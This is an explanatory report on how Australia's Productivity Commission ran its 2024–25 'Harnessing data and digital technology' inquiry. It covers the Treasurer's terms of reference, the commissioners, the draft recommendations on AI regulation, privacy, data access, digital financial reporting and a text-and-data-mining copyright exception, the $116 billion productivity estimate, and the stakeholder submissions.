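# Australia's Productivity Commission inquiry "Harnessing data and digital technology": origins and process

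## How the Treasurer commissioned the inquiry and what it was asked to do

Australia's Productivity Commission (PC) ran the public inquiry "Harnessing data and digital technology" from December 2024 to December 2025. The PC is the Australian Government's independent research and advisory body on economic, social and environmental questions. The Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, commissioned the inquiry as one of five, each matching a "pillar" of the government's plan to raise productivity. PC commissioners Stephen King and Julie Abramson led the inquiry. They published an interim report in August 2025, and on 10 December they signed the final report, which contains recommendations on artificial intelligence (AI), copyright, access to data, privacy law and company financial reporting.

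### The PC and its inquiries

The PC works under its own Act of Parliament, passed in 1998. In May 2025 it had eleven commissioners, according to its *Incoming Government Brief* (2025), written for ministers just after that month's election. The Governor-General appoints them for terms of up to five years and can remove one only on grounds listed in the Act, such as misbehaviour, bankruptcy or failure to disclose a conflict of interest. The government decides most of what the PC works on, but the PC bases its conclusions on its "own analyses and judgments", according to its *How we operate*.

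An inquiry starts with a reference, a written instruction from the Treasurer. Under section 11 of the *Productivity Commission Act 1998* (Attorney-General's Department compilation, June 2008), the Treasurer may set a deadline and may require public hearings, a draft report for the public, or recommendations. The PC must comply with any of these requirements the Treasurer imposes. It may also make recommendations on any other matter relevant to the one referred.

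The Productivity Commission's (PC's) *Inquiries, research and advice requested by government* describes the usual steps that follow. The PC advertises the inquiry, visits interested parties, releases an issues paper calling for written submissions, publishes an interim report and takes a second round of submissions. It also holds hearings if the terms of reference require them. The final report goes to the government, and the Treasurer must table it (formally present it) in each House of Parliament within 25 sitting days of receiving it. Parliament sits for only part of the year, so this can take months, but a government cannot lawfully withhold an inquiry report.

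The Productivity Commission cannot make rules or spend money on reforms, so its recommendations take effect only if a minister or Parliament acts on them. It says governments are "not obliged to follow our advice", but that they typically accept more recommendations than they reject and sometimes adopt a rejected one years later. It gives no figures for either claim.

Section 8 of the Act also lists needs to which the PC must "have regard" in all its work. The first is to raise productivity, and the second is to reduce regulation of industry where this fits the government's social and economic goals. The interests of employees, consumers and the wider community come further down. The second item is relevant to the PC's work on AI and privacy because it means Parliament told the PC to look for regulation that Australia could do without. Under the same section, the PC must set out a variety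 of viewpoints and options in its reports. If a report relies on formal economic modelling, the PC must use at least two models where practicable, or appoint an independent panel to review the work.

### Slow growth and the five pillars

The government commissioned the five inquiries because productivity growth was slow. In the ten years to 2020, Australian productivity grew by an average of 1.1 per cent a year, barely half the rate of the 1990s and the slowest decade in sixty years. Chalmers gave these figures in a speech on 13 November 2024, published as Treasury's *Address to the Australian Business Economists* (2024). Treasury had already cut its long-run productivity growth assumption in 2022, from 1.5 to 1.2 per cent a year. Compounded over forty years, the first rate raises output per hour by about 81 per cent and the second by about 61 per cent. Treasury attributed roughly half of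 the cut to the changing mix of industries, which policy can do only a limited amount about, in part because more people now work in services, where productivity tends to grow slowly.

The government had set out its five pillars in 2023:

- a dynamic and resilient economy
- a skilled and adaptable workforce
- data and digital technology
- quality care, delivered more efficiently
- cheaper, cleaner energy and the net zero transformation.

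In November 2023 the government included an earlier wording of them in its *Statement of Expectations* (2023), the first such statement in the PC's 25-year history. It expected the PC to "take account of" this agenda in its research and work program. The government also committed to asking, in future terms of reference, for advice on the feasibility and risks of implementing the PC's proposals, and it reaffirmed the PC's independence.

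Crikey, an Australian news outlet, saw a contradiction between the PC's traditional role of looking sceptically at government intervention and the Statement's listed aim of making Australia a "renewable energy superpower". The PC would now have to take account of an intervention it might otherwise criticise. This objection has some force for energy but less for the third theme, which the Statement named only as "Harnessing data and digital technologies", without tying the PC to a particular policy. The PC did not object publicly. In its reply (Productivity Commission 2024), its Chair, Danielle Wood, wrote that the commissioners and staff looked forward to delivering on the Statement.

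A year later, in the November 2024 speech, Chalmers announced that he would "very soon" commission a separate inquiry on each pillar, which he had discussed with Wood the week before. He said the new inquiries would be "more targeted, tangible and timely" than the PC's existing five-yearly review of productivity. By targeted he meant focused on reforms with a measurable effect, and by tangible he meant practical recommendations with advice on how to carry them out. On timing, a federal election was due by May 2025, and Chalmers wanted up-to-date advice at the start of the next parliamentary term, with interim reports in mid-2025 and final advice by the end of that year.

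### What the 2023 review had already covered

The review Chalmers had in mind reached the government on 7 February 2023. The Productivity Commission's *Advancing Prosperity* (2023) records that the government tabled and released it on 17 March. According to Treasury's *Productivity Commission 5-year inquiry* (2023), it ran to almost a thousand pages in nine volumes and made 71 recommendations, so the wish for something more targeted is understandable.

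The claim to be more tangible is weaker. Chalmers's predecessor, Frydenberg, commissioned that review in February 2022. In *Terms of reference*, he asked for an "actionable roadmap" in which each recommendation came with an estimate of its benefit, an owner and a timeframe. On paper, that is stricter than what Chalmers later asked for. Frydenberg also named data and digital innovation as a priority sector.

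Volume 4 of the Productivity Commission's *5-year Productivity Inquiry* (2023) dealt with that sector. It identified three areas where government could help businesses adopt new tools: regional internet infrastructure, data sharing and digital skills. It also discussed trust, including cyber security and the ethical use of technology. Several of its conclusions closely resemble what the Commission wrote in 2025.

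One concerned the Consumer Data Right (CDR), a scheme that lets consumers share data held about them with accredited businesses. The PC found that it was a good foundation but had low uptake. In banking, the first sector to join, only 38 businesses were accredited to receive data in December 2022, while 114 held data that customers could ask them to share.

The PC accepted that privacy safeguards were clearly needed but warned against an "overly legalistic focus" on them. It cited an estimate by Presidente and Frey that firms' profits fell by 8 per cent and their sales by 2 per cent after the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation came in, with smaller firms bearing most of the loss. The PC concluded that anyone changing Australian privacy law should consider the harm to data use and competition as well as the legal protection gained.

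The PC observed that governments broadly agreed on ethical principles for AI but were still working out how to put them into practice. It found that any intervention should target high-risk areas and follow consultation with industry and technical experts. It left open how much to regulate those areas, and discussed the European Union's proposed AI Act at some length without rejecting it.

The volume's table of contents has no heading for copyright or digital financial reporting, but much of the 2025 inquiry revisited topics that the PC had covered less than two years before it received the new reference.

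### The Prime Minister's approval

Chalmers wrote to the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, on 11 December 2024 to seek agreement before commissioning the inquiries. Patrick Gorman, the Assistant Minister to the Prime Minister, replied for Albanese and agreed to the five inquiries and to Chalmers formally commissioning them by 13 December (Gorman 2024). He noted that they would run for 12 months, with interim reports in mid-2025, and be funded "within the PC's existing resourcing".

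That last condition mattered for a body of the Productivity Commission's size. It had an average of 187 staff in 2024–25 and a budget of $38.9 million, which it expected to rise to $39.3 million the following year. By May 2025 it had eight government commissions under way, five of which were the pillar inquiries.

Gorman also asked that the PC consider gender equality in each inquiry. He further asked that it consider how productivity improvements could help the government meet its commitments under the National Agreement on Closing the Gap, an agreement between Australian governments and Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander organisations to overcome entrenched inequality. Neither request appears in the terms of reference that Chalmers then issued.

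Gorman sent copies of the letter to the ministers for finance, energy, health, employment and skills, and to the assistant minister for competition. The copy list does not include the Attorney-General, whose portfolio covered both copyright and privacy law, although Gorman was himself also an assistant minister to the Attorney-General. The omission is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the government not expecting the data inquiry to extend to copyright.

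### The terms of reference

Chalmers commissioned the inquiries on 13 December 2024 and announced them the same day in Treasury's *New PC inquiries on the five pillars of productivity* (2024). A single set of terms of reference, under two pages long, covers all five inquiries. The Productivity Commission's final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), includes the full text at the front.

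The Treasurer's request opens with its legal basis, Parts 2 and 3 of the Productivity Commission Act, under which these are formal inquiries whose reports must be tabled. It then asks the Commission to identify priority reforms under each pillar and develop "actionable recommendations". A background passage repeats the figures on slow growth and lists some causes, including weaker competition and the slower spread of new technology between firms.

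The scope clause lists the pillars as items (a) to (e). Item (c), which reads "Harnessing data and digital technology", is the only instruction specific to this inquiry.

The Treasurer also asked the PC to "have regard" to several documents. Three are reviews of competition and economic dynamism: the Treasury's Competition Taskforce, the National Competition Review and an inquiry by the House of Representatives economics committee. The others are general statements of government policy, such as the Intergenerational Report, the Employment White Paper and the legislated emissions targets. None is specifically about data, privacy or AI.

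Under the next clause, the PC was to recognise the findings of recent reviews and take into account "Government reforms and reform directions". This instruction was awkward for AI because in late 2024 the government was consulting on mandatory guardrails (binding obligations for AI in high-risk settings). But the PC did not have to endorse the government's directions, and in its final report a year later it classed those guardrails as a last resort.

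Chalmers asked the PC to engage widely, invite public submissions and work actively with the federal, state and territory governments. He did not require public hearings. Under the 2008 text of the Act, the Chair can demand information and documents by written notice only in inquiries with compulsory hearings and for certain complaints about government businesses. The PC would therefore have to rely on information people volunteered and on its own research.

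Chalmers also asked for quantitative analysis of the benefits "where possible", such as long-run effects on gross domestic product, gains to households and their distribution across different groups, or better services. He acknowledged that some important areas are hard to measure. He requested an interim report with preliminary recommendations in the middle of 2025, and a final report within 12 months of the commission receiving the terms of reference, with advice on the feasibility and risks of implementation. These terms turned the promise in the 2023 Statement of Expectations into an instruction.

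The words "artificial intelligence" and "copyright" do not appear in any of this. In his November speech, Chalmers mentioned AI only once, in a list of global economic shifts, and his discussion of the data pillar covered broadband, satellites, quantum computing and digital identity. The PC framed the inquiry just as openly on its first web page, asking how Australia could make better use of data and digital technology to raise productivity growth, speed up innovation and improve government services.

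The PC chose the subjects. Its May 2025 brief to the incoming government describes the topics as "shortlisted by the PC", and the four under this pillar are privacy, consumer data, digital financial reporting and AI. AI was a predictable choice, given the pillar's name and how much the PC had already published on it. Copyright was still not among the topics in May 2025. It came into the inquiry through AI, because developers train AI models on material that other people own.

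### The commissioners

The inquiry's two commissioners, Stephen King and Julie Abramson, both worked part-time for the PC. King is an economist who specialises in competition and regulation. He has a doctorate from Harvard and was dean of business and economics at Monash University from 2009 to 2011. According to the Productivity Commission's *Stephen King*, he had earlier been a member of the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, the national competition regulator, and chaired its mergers committee. He joined the PC in 2016. Abramson, a commissioner since December 2015, is a lawyer with more than thirty years of regulatory experience. The Productivity Commission's *Julie Abramson* lists work for the corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, and for National Australia Bank, as well as particular expertise in financial services and competition policy.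 Assistant Commissioner Jared Dent led the staff who did the inquiry's daily work.

King's views on AI regulation were on record in the Productivity Commission's *Making the most of the AI opportunity* (2024), a research paper he had worked on in January 2024. The paper proposes a sequence of tests for any harm that AI might cause. Governments should first check whether existing law covers the harm and, if it doesn't, whether clarifying or amending that law would close the gap. Only then should they consider a new rule, and only if its benefits exceed its costs. The paper's example is an AI system that plays inaudible sounds to keep truck drivers at the wheel for too long, a use that comes up in discussion of the European Union's AI Act. Australian law already limits driving hours, so the Commission saw no need for an AI rule. It also wanted governments to compare the risk of an AI system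 with what happens without it. For instance, they should compare a self-driving car with a safe, licensed human driver, not with a world with no road deaths.

Eight months later, King (2024) put the case more bluntly under his own name in *The best way to regulate AI might be not to specifically regulate AI*. He wrote that calls for new AI-specific regulation were "largely misguided". He argued that consumer, privacy and discrimination law already covered most uses of AI, and that regulators should run test cases to make that clear. Developers might skip Australia's small market if it wrote its own peculiar rules, so he argued that any special rules that proved necessary should start from those already in place overseas. He granted that some laws would need amending and that a few new ones might follow.

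On the day of the announcement, Cropp (2024), in *Privacy skeptic to lead Australian data productivity inquiry*, reported for the regulatory news service MLex that the inquiry's overseer had a "longstanding skepticism" towards data privacy laws and AI regulation. On AI, that was a fair description of King's article. The choice of commissioner did not necessarily settle the outcome, since the January paper was the PC's own and the duty to have regard to reducing regulation binds every commissioner. But the inquiry did begin with a worked-out position on AI, which people who favoured new AI laws would have to persuade the PC to change.

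The Act requires a commissioner to tell the Chair about any interest that could conflict with the work, but this rule does not cover opinions. The Chair then either takes the commissioner off the work or makes sure that the report discloses the interest. The final report includes two disclosures by King, so the Chair took the second option. The first was that he was leading the statutory review of the Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022, which lets federal agencies share public sector data with accredited users for projects in the public interest. The second was that he had a part-time post as a Professor of Practice in economics at Monash University and an association with the Digital Lab in its business school. The first was more closely related to the inquiry's subject, because King was advising the government on two sets of data-sharing rules at the same time. The report lists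 no disclosure by Abramson.

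## From a public call for ideas to the interim report

On 5 December 2024, eight days before Chalmers issued its terms of reference, the PC invited anyone in Australia to suggest a way of raising productivity. The exercise, called "Australia's Productivity Pitch", was its first attempt at crowdsourcing. In the announcement, *Australia's Productivity Pitch* (Productivity Commission, 2024), chair Danielle Wood asked builders, teachers and care workers in particular to contribute. The PC planned to combine the public's ideas with its own research and pick three to five reforms to explore under each pillar.

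### What the public suggested

The Pitch closed on 15 January 2025 with more than 500 ideas across the five inquiries. In February, the Productivity Commission published a selection of them in *Australia's Productivity Pitch*. According to that summary, 12 per cent of the ideas, or roughly 60, concerned data and digital technology. Three times as many concerned the first pillar, a dynamic economy.

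The selected ideas on data and digital technology include better internet infrastructure in the regions, a more capable public service, compulsory use of digital tools in large government construction projects, a new framework for drones, and research funding equal to 3 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP). Another is a data council to govern data sharing and privacy. AI comes up once, in connection with dental care.

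The ideas in the summary overlap little with the subjects the PC chose. The data council relates to two of them, privacy and consumer data, but the summary contains nothing on company financial reports or how to regulate AI. People may still have sent in ideas on both, since the summary is only a selection.

Some popular subjects probably dropped out because the government was already working on them. The Productivity Commission wrote in its interim report that it had looked at work elsewhere in government, including a 2024 review of regional telecommunications. The government was also setting up a "comprehensive review" of research and development, according to the Australian Treasury (2024).

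To make its choices, the PC drew on the Pitch, meetings with experts and interested groups, and its own research. In its research on AI, it had already favoured relying on existing law, a preference it had repeated in a submission on adopting AI.

### Fifteen reform areas and a questionnaire

On its first web page for the inquiry, the Productivity Commission promised an issues paper in February or March 2025 to help people prepare submissions. In May, it instead released a list of reform areas with a questionnaire on each inquiry.

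The PC gave the material to the Treasurer and Treasury on 7 May and announced it to the public on 18 May, in the Productivity Commission's *PC opens consultation on reform areas for productivity inquiries* (2025). The list had 15 reform areas, ranging from corporate tax to school resources and approvals for energy projects. Four belonged to the data and digital inquiry, more than to any other:

- privacy rules that support innovation by focusing on outcomes
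- consumers' rights to get at data about themselves
- digital financial reporting by companies
- AI's potential to raise productivity.

In its 8 May brief to the incoming government, the Productivity Commission said the privacy item aimed to "support safe data access and handling". By 18 May the aim was to "support innovation". The Commission did not explain the change in either document, and it returned to safe data access in the title of its interim report's privacy chapter. The policy idea of judging businesses by outcomes stayed the same throughout.

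Wood stressed that the reform areas were a starting point for research and consultation, "not recommendations". The questionnaire was open from 19 May to 6 June. The news agency AAP reported that AI experts welcomed the PC's interest because local businesses were holding back investment until the government issued rules. AAP also noted that Ed Husic, the minister responsible for those rules, had just lost the portfolio in a reshuffle.

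### Who took part

An appendix to the interim report lists 75 questionnaire responses, 46 submissions sent by email and the Productivity Commission's meetings with 84 individuals and organisations. Several organisations appear in more than one list, so there were fewer than 205 separate participants. The deadline was 6 June, but the Commission also counted the first submission from ADMA, an association of data-driven marketers and advertisers, which is dated 10 July.

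The PC met regulators, government departments, banks, consumer groups, the Australian Council of Trade Unions and large technology companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. On copyright, it met the Australian Copyright Council and the Copyright Agency, which licenses the use of written and visual works. The balance of these meetings later drew complaints. Writers, musicians, publishers and screen workers were better represented in the questionnaire. At least eight responses came from bodies acting for creators or rights holders, even though none of the May reform areas mentioned copyright.

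### The draft recommendations on AI

The Productivity Commission released the interim report on 5 August 2025 at 10:30 pm. It was the third of five interim reports released over two weeks, according to the commission's *Five pillars of productivity inquiries*. The report contained seven draft recommendations, three of them on AI.

The AI chapter deals almost entirely with regulation. The Productivity Commission accepted that digital infrastructure, skills and the government's own use of AI also mattered, but said other inquiries overlapped with some of these topics. Its other reasons for focusing on regulation included industry's calls for certainty and what it called "concerning proposals for the regulation of AI in Australia".

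The interim report's first draft recommendation was that the government should finish, publish and act on its gap analyses, and start new ones wherever none had begun. Each gap analysis reviews one area of law, starting from how people use AI in that area and applying much the same tests as the PC's January 2024 paper.

The PC's model was a review of medical device regulation by the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), the national regulator of medicines and medical devices. The TGA had found its framework robust but thought some legal definitions might need adjusting to fit AI products. The health department had also finished a review and reached similar results. Two other reviews, on consumer law and copyright, were unfinished or had no public results.

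Under the second draft recommendation, the government should consider AI-specific regulation only where it cannot adapt existing rules well enough and where a technology-neutral rule, one that applies whatever tool a person uses, is not feasible. As an example of a technology-neutral rule, Parliament dealt with sexually explicit deepfakes in 2024 by banning the sharing of sexual images without consent, whether the images are real or fake.

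This reflects the PC's view that few of AI's risks are wholly new. It pointed out that deepfakes, attempts to manipulate public opinion, copyright infringement and heavy energy use all existed before today's AI, though it acknowledged that AI can make some of them cheaper and more common. These examples fit the argument fairly easily, but the PC also listed "loss of control" among the possible harms and did not say which existing law would cover it.

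The third draft recommendation was to pause work on the mandatory guardrails until the gap analyses were complete. The industry department had published ten voluntary guardrails in August 2024, covering practices such as testing models and planning for risks. A month later it proposed a nearly identical binding set for high-risk AI. The PC thought the voluntary version useful, especially for small businesses, but objected that the binding set would apply to every high-risk use, even where other rules already controlled the risk. It also objected to the department's proposal to treat any general-purpose model above some level of capability as high-risk by default, which could cover ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

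The PC's best evidence of duplication came from medical devices. The TGA had found close parallels to all ten guardrails in its existing rules, so a company selling an AI-based device would have to prove the same things twice. But medical devices are closely regulated, and the overlap is likely to be smaller in industries without a specialist regulator.

The PC also argued that the prospect of new rules was already discouraging investment. The Australian Information Industry Association had told it of a "wait-and-see" effect, and Montu, a healthcare company, had reported hesitancy in adopting AI. The PC admitted that it could not tell how much these worries had reduced investment.

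A pause does not obviously end the uncertainty for businesses. MYOB, an accounting software company, had asked for clarity about the guardrails, including a possible timeline, but the PC set no deadline for the gap analyses beyond "as soon as possible". The PC instead proposed that the government declare a strong preference for technology-neutral rules within existing frameworks, so that businesses could largely rule out a costly economy-wide AI law.

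### Data access, privacy and financial reporting

The fourth draft recommendation was to give people and businesses cheaper and more flexible ways to get data about themselves. The Consumer Data Right (CDR) was meant to spread across the economy, but the Productivity Commission judged its requirements too onerous for most sectors. Banks reported spending $1.5 billion on it by 2024, and about 226,000 consumers used it in the first half of that year. The Commission suggested industry codes that would let customers download less sensitive data from time to time, and common technical standards where data has to be transferred more often. For example, farmers might combine data from different makes of machinery, and tenants might show a new landlord their record of paying rent on time. The CDR would continue for uses that need its stronger safeguards.

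Two draft recommendations concerned the Privacy Act. The PC wanted to let businesses choose between following the Act's existing procedures and meeting a standard based on outcomes. It argued that consent forms and privacy policies cost businesses money but do little to protect people, and cited an estimate that reading every policy one encounters would take nearly 46 hours a month.

The draft recommendation did not define the outcomes, but the next day, in an article republished as Startup Daily's *The Productivity Commission's take on AI regulation, data, privacy* (2025), a co-author of the interim report wrote that a business would comply if it used identifiable data in consumers' best interests. Businesses worried about costs supported an outcomes-based approach, and so did *Productivity Commission Pillar 3*, a submission to the inquiry, partly because years of issue-by-issue rules had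 left general data and consumer law out of date.

The PC also advised against a "right to erasure", which would let people require an organisation to delete data about them. It expected high compliance costs and uncertain benefits for privacy.

The last draft recommendation would drop the requirement for paper or PDF financial reports and instead require listed companies and other "disclosing entities" to lodge them in a form that computers can read. Companies could file digitally from 2010, but by 2020 none had.

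### The question about copyright

The AI chapter included copyright as a case study. Training an AI model involves copying the material it learns from, at least temporarily, and in Australia that generally requires the copyright owner's permission. The main exceptions, known as fair dealing, cover listed purposes such as research, criticism and news reporting, and the copying must also be fair. Text and data mining, which uses computers to find patterns in large amounts of material, is not a listed purpose.

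The Productivity Commission set out three options: leave the law alone, make licensing easier, or add a fair dealing exception for text and data mining. It said it was "considering whether there is a case" for the exception and put the matter to the public as "Information request 1.1", separate from the draft recommendations. The Commission first asked whether copyright law, including licensing, needed reform at all. It then sought feedback on "the proposal to amend" the Copyright Act to include the exception. It also asked about the costs, benefits and risks, whether the exception should be limited to non-commercial uses, and whether the law or a regulator should spell out which uses are fair.

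So the PC did not recommend the exception, even in draft. The Copyright Agency's *PC Interim Report on Harnessing Data and Digital Technology* (2025) also reported this. Still, the word "proposal" and a question about how "the exception" should be implemented gave rights holders some reason to think the PC leaned towards it. The PC had also previously recommended a broader American-style "fair use" exception, which the government had declined to adopt.

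In 2025 the PC made a modest case for a copyright exception. It noted that large models were trained overseas, beyond the reach of Australian copyright law, and doubted that an exception would affect whether Australians could use them. It was also unsure whether an exception would bring such training to Australia. It thought the change was more likely to help research institutions or medical technology firms build smaller, specialised models. The PC added that an exception would not be a "blank cheque", since each use would still have to be fair.

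### The $116 billion estimate

Chalmers had asked for measurable benefits where possible. The Productivity Commission suggested that the reforms to data access, privacy and financial reporting would together bring a gain of about $13 billion a year within a decade, a midpoint between the results of cautious and optimistic methods. It then assumed that each reform might contribute between 10 and 75 per cent of the total. The top of that range gives its much-quoted figure of up to $10 billion a year for data access.

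The PC started from studies of AI's effect on multifactor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. The estimates ranged from 0.5 to 13 per cent over ten years. The lowest came from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who multiplied the share of economic activity that AI would affect by the productivity gain in that share. The PC kept his method but changed two of his assumptions.

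| Step | Acemoglu | PC |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could help with | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI would pay | 23% | 70% |
| Economic activity affected | 4.6% | 14% |
| Productivity gain in that activity | 11.5% | 16.4% |
| Gain across the whole economy | 0.53% | 2.3% |

The 70 per cent figure is an average. The PC assumed that half of AI adoption would use systems built for a single firm, which would be cost-effective for 50 per cent of suitable tasks as computing costs fell. The other half would use ready-made products shared by many firms, which would be cost-effective for 90 per cent.

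The PC changed the productivity gain to include savings in capital. Acemoglu and the PC both assumed that AI saves 21.5 per cent of the labour in an affected task. Acemoglu counted only labour, but the PC assumed that in half of cases AI would save capital too, because a programmer who works faster also gets more out of a laptop and an office. The gain is the full 21.5 per cent in those cases and 11.4 per cent in the rest (21.5 per cent multiplied by labour's 53 per cent share of income), for an average of 16.4 per cent.

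To convert the result into labour productivity, the PC divided 2.3 per cent by the same labour share, 0.53, and got about 4.3 per cent. The division allows for the equipment and buildings that businesses are assumed to add in proportion as output rises. If population and working hours don't change, GDP rises by the same percentage. With Australia's 2023–24 GDP at $2.67 trillion, a 4.3 per cent rise is about $116 billion, or $4,300 a person.

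The $116 billion is therefore an increase in the yearly level of GDP after a decade of AI adoption. It is easy to misread as a ten-year total because the Productivity Commission's media release said that AI would likely add more than $116 billion to economic activity "over the next decade". The PC said that it could not directly estimate the effect of its AI reforms, so the figure is not the value of its three AI recommendations. It indicates how much might be at stake if regulation hindered AI adoption, but not how much the guardrails would have cost.

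The PC called the conversion "back of the envelope" and acknowledged considerable uncertainty. The same conversion gives about $27 billion for the lowest study and about $655 billion for the highest. Most of the gap between Acemoglu's estimate and the PC's comes from the adoption rate. Using his rate of 23 per cent with the PC's other figures would give about $38 billion.

The estimate also reflects the evidence available in mid-2025. One of the adoption studies used 2022 computing prices, and most of the evidence on individual tasks came from AI models that were already old. The PC noted that gains were growing as the technology improved, and it treated 2.3 per cent as conservative partly for this reason. It repeated the 2.3 and 4.3 per cent estimates in its final report that December, which the legal blog barnoldlaw (2025) quotes in *Productivity*.

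## Submissions on the interim report and the dispute over consultation

The PC gave the public until 15 September 2025, just under six weeks, to comment on the interim report. It held a webinar, called for written submissions and continued to meet interested parties. It had received 46 submissions before August and reports a final total of 774, so about 728 came in response to the interim report. By King's count, more than 400 dealt with copyright, on which the PC had asked questions but made no draft recommendation.

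The PC also counted 75 questionnaire responses, all submitted before the interim report, and 193 meetings with 138 "individual organisations". The 138 include about two dozen people listed under their own names, many of them academics. The deadline was not strict, since the PC listed a submission that the Law Council of Australia dates to 29 September.

Most of the early submissions came from companies, industry associations and public bodies. After August, hundreds of individuals wrote in, more than 160 of them anonymously. No organisation appears between submissions 604 and 755, which suggests an organised campaign, although the PC's list does not give the subject of each submission. Foreign rights holders' groups, including the Association of American Publishers and the record industry body IFPI, also took part. The PC released a companion paper on the feedback, *What we heard*, with its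 final report.

### Three roundtables

The PC held three roundtables in three days. The first, on 29 September, covered data from farm machinery, one of the interim report's main examples of data that people cannot easily access. The 15 participants included three from the National Farmers' Federation and others from agricultural technology firms, the Treasury and the competition regulator. Yamaha Agriculture was the only large machinery maker present.

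The copyright roundtable on 30 September also had 15 participants. Six came from groups representing creators or rights holders: two organisations that collect licence fees, and bodies for authors, publishers, record companies and media workers. Four came from Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and the Tech Council of Australia. The other five included a copyright academic and representatives of the Law Council and the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU). The law firm King & Wood Mallesons hosted and ran the discussion.

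On 1 October, 17 people discussed ways of giving consumers access to their data. Most came from government bodies, data businesses and payment or retail firms. The Consumer Policy Research Centre was the only consumer group.

### Positions on AI regulation

Business groups broadly supported the PC's three draft recommendations on AI, which favoured existing law over new rules. ADMA, the marketing association, said all three were "largely aligned" with its earlier call for proportionate, risk-based rules. According to the PC's interim report, the bank Westpac had argued during the government's 2024 consultation on AI guardrails that financial firms already faced extensive regulation, much of which would apply when they used AI, and that an overly burdensome regime would harm innovation.

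In a summary of its submission, the Human Technology Institute (2025), a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney, instead called for a "proactive regulatory response" that would deal with AI's harms and spread the gains from productivity to individuals. It warned that Australia could otherwise miss many of the benefits. The university publicised this position under the headline "Australia Needs Regulatory Certainty for Artificial Intelligence".

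Both sides wanted certainty but disagreed about how to get it. The PC thought new guardrails would add to uncertainty, because they would overlap with other laws and might need courts to clarify their meaning. The institute thought businesses and the public needed the government to act. Relying on existing law also leaves uncertainty, because a company that doesn't know how an old law applies to AI has to wait for a regulator or court to decide.

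Other critics questioned the economic case. In *Submission to Productivity Commission Pillar 3*, a response to the interim report's sections on AI and privacy, Sheard, Suzor and other academics doubted the "much-hyped productivity gains". The think tank Per Capita argued in its *Submission to the Productivity Commission's Five pillars of productivity inquiry* (2025) that the gains were neither clear nor guaranteed, and that the debate was ignoring problems such as harm to workers, breaches of copyright and privacy, and inequality. It also mentioned "cognitive debt", the idea that people may lose some of their skills by handing their thinking to AI.

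These objections point to a gap in the PC's estimate of $116 billion a year in extra output, which did not subtract such harms. But they do not show that the estimate was too high, since it relied largely on evidence from older AI models.

The Media, Entertainment & Arts Alliance (MEAA), a union for journalists, performers and other media workers, was more concerned with who would benefit. Its *Submission to the Productivity Commission Interim Report* (2025) called the assumption that higher productivity automatically raises real wages "increasingly tenuous". The interim report's headline figure per person did not show who would benefit, because it was the national total divided by the population.

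Several groups that work on AI safety also made submissions. Good Ancestors and Global Shield Australia had answered the questionnaire in May or June, and both wrote again after August. So did the Gradient Institute and PauseAI Australia. These groups were among the participants most likely to press the PC on loss of control, a harm for which it had identified no existing law, but none of the four appears in its lists of meetings or roundtable participants, even in the final report.

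### Positions on data and financial reporting

The proposals on data access and company reporting drew less public attention. The PC had called the Consumer Data Right (CDR) too onerous for most sectors. The competition regulator, the ACCC, defended the CDR's safeguards, saying the scheme depends on consumers' explicit, informed consent and on secure transfers between trusted parties. It said simpler ways of sharing data would need "sufficient consumer protections" and warned that criminals could misuse data products for scams or fraud.

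Digital financial reporting had unusually broad support. The ACTU, the United Workers Union, the Australian Securities Exchange and the accounting firms EY and KPMG endorsed making it compulsory for at least some companies. The corporate regulator, ASIC, explained why the voluntary system had failed: companies did not file digital reports because investors and analysts were not set up to use them, and analysts did not update their systems because there were no digital reports to read.

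Large companies were more cautious about the cost. The Group of 100, which represents their finance chiefs, suggested a 12-month pilot followed by a limited mandate for another 12 months. XBRL International, which promotes the reporting standard and has an interest in its adoption, said that tagging and review would take three to ten person-days. A large listed company typically spends more than a thousand person-days on its annual report.

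National Australia Bank suggested that AI could extract the same information from ordinary reports. In reply, the PC cited a 2025 study of American reports in which the best language models scored about 70 per cent at extracting figures, but less than 20 per cent at matching them to the correct standard category. Those scores are a poor guide to what AI can do at the end of 2026. The PC's more lasting point was that AI tools also work better with data that companies have already labelled consistently.

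### Arguments over the copyright exception

Rights holders opposed an exception for text and data mining. In its *Response to Productivity Commission interim report* (2025), Copyright Agency said that Australia did not need an exception to develop AI or host data centres. It argued that one would harm the creative industries and eventually AI itself, which relies on new, high-quality content. It also said that demand for an exception came mainly from multinational companies pursuing a global position.

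In its interim report, the PC had already conceded part of the first argument, at least for large models. The remaining disagreement was largely about whether developers of smaller, specialised models could get the material they needed through licences.

The Australian Society of Authors (2025) supported the "ethical, responsible, and sustainable" development of AI, which in its view depends on licensing. A developer can negotiate with each author directly or buy a collective licence from an organisation that acts for many copyright owners. But the licensing market was still developing. The Copyright Agency had told the PC that its annual business licence now let staff put news content into prompts for AI tools, but the agency was still discussing licences for the datasets that developers might use to train models.

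The Australian Screen Industry Guilds took a harder line, saying in its submission that AI had been built "on the back of stolen intellectual property" and that Australia could not benefit until creative workers had transparency, consent and continuing compensation. This demand concerned copying that had already happened, mostly abroad and so beyond the reach of Australian law. Rejecting the exception would not by itself compensate creators for that copying, though it would protect them from some future uses.

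Those who opposed an exception did not necessarily oppose AI. Film and games bodies, including Ausfilm and the Interactive Games & Entertainment Association, told the PC that their industries used AI for visual effects and other production work.

The Law Council thought the copyright system was unlikely to need major reform. Its view was useful support for rights holders because the Council represents the legal profession rather than one side of the market.

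### Whether the PC had consulted creators

Creative groups also objected to the PC's process, saying it had met with technology companies but not with them, had not modelled the effect on their industries and had already made up its mind.

The first complaint can be partly checked against the lists of participants in the two reports. By August 2025, the PC had met the large technology companies and three technology industry associations. On the copyright side, it had met the Copyright Agency, the Australian Copyright Council and the government department responsible for the arts. It had not met any guild or trade association specifically for writers, musicians, publishers or screen workers.

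The final list has 53 new names. At least 11 are bodies representing creators or rights holders, and another is Creative Australia, the government's arts funding agency. Nine are academics, most specialising in copyright or related law. The table shows how the PC heard from some of the main creative groups.

| Group | Written response before August | Met before interim report | Met by final report | At copyright roundtable |
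|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright Agency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Australian Copyright Council | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Australian Society of Authors | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Australian Publishers Association | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Australian Recording Industry Association | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
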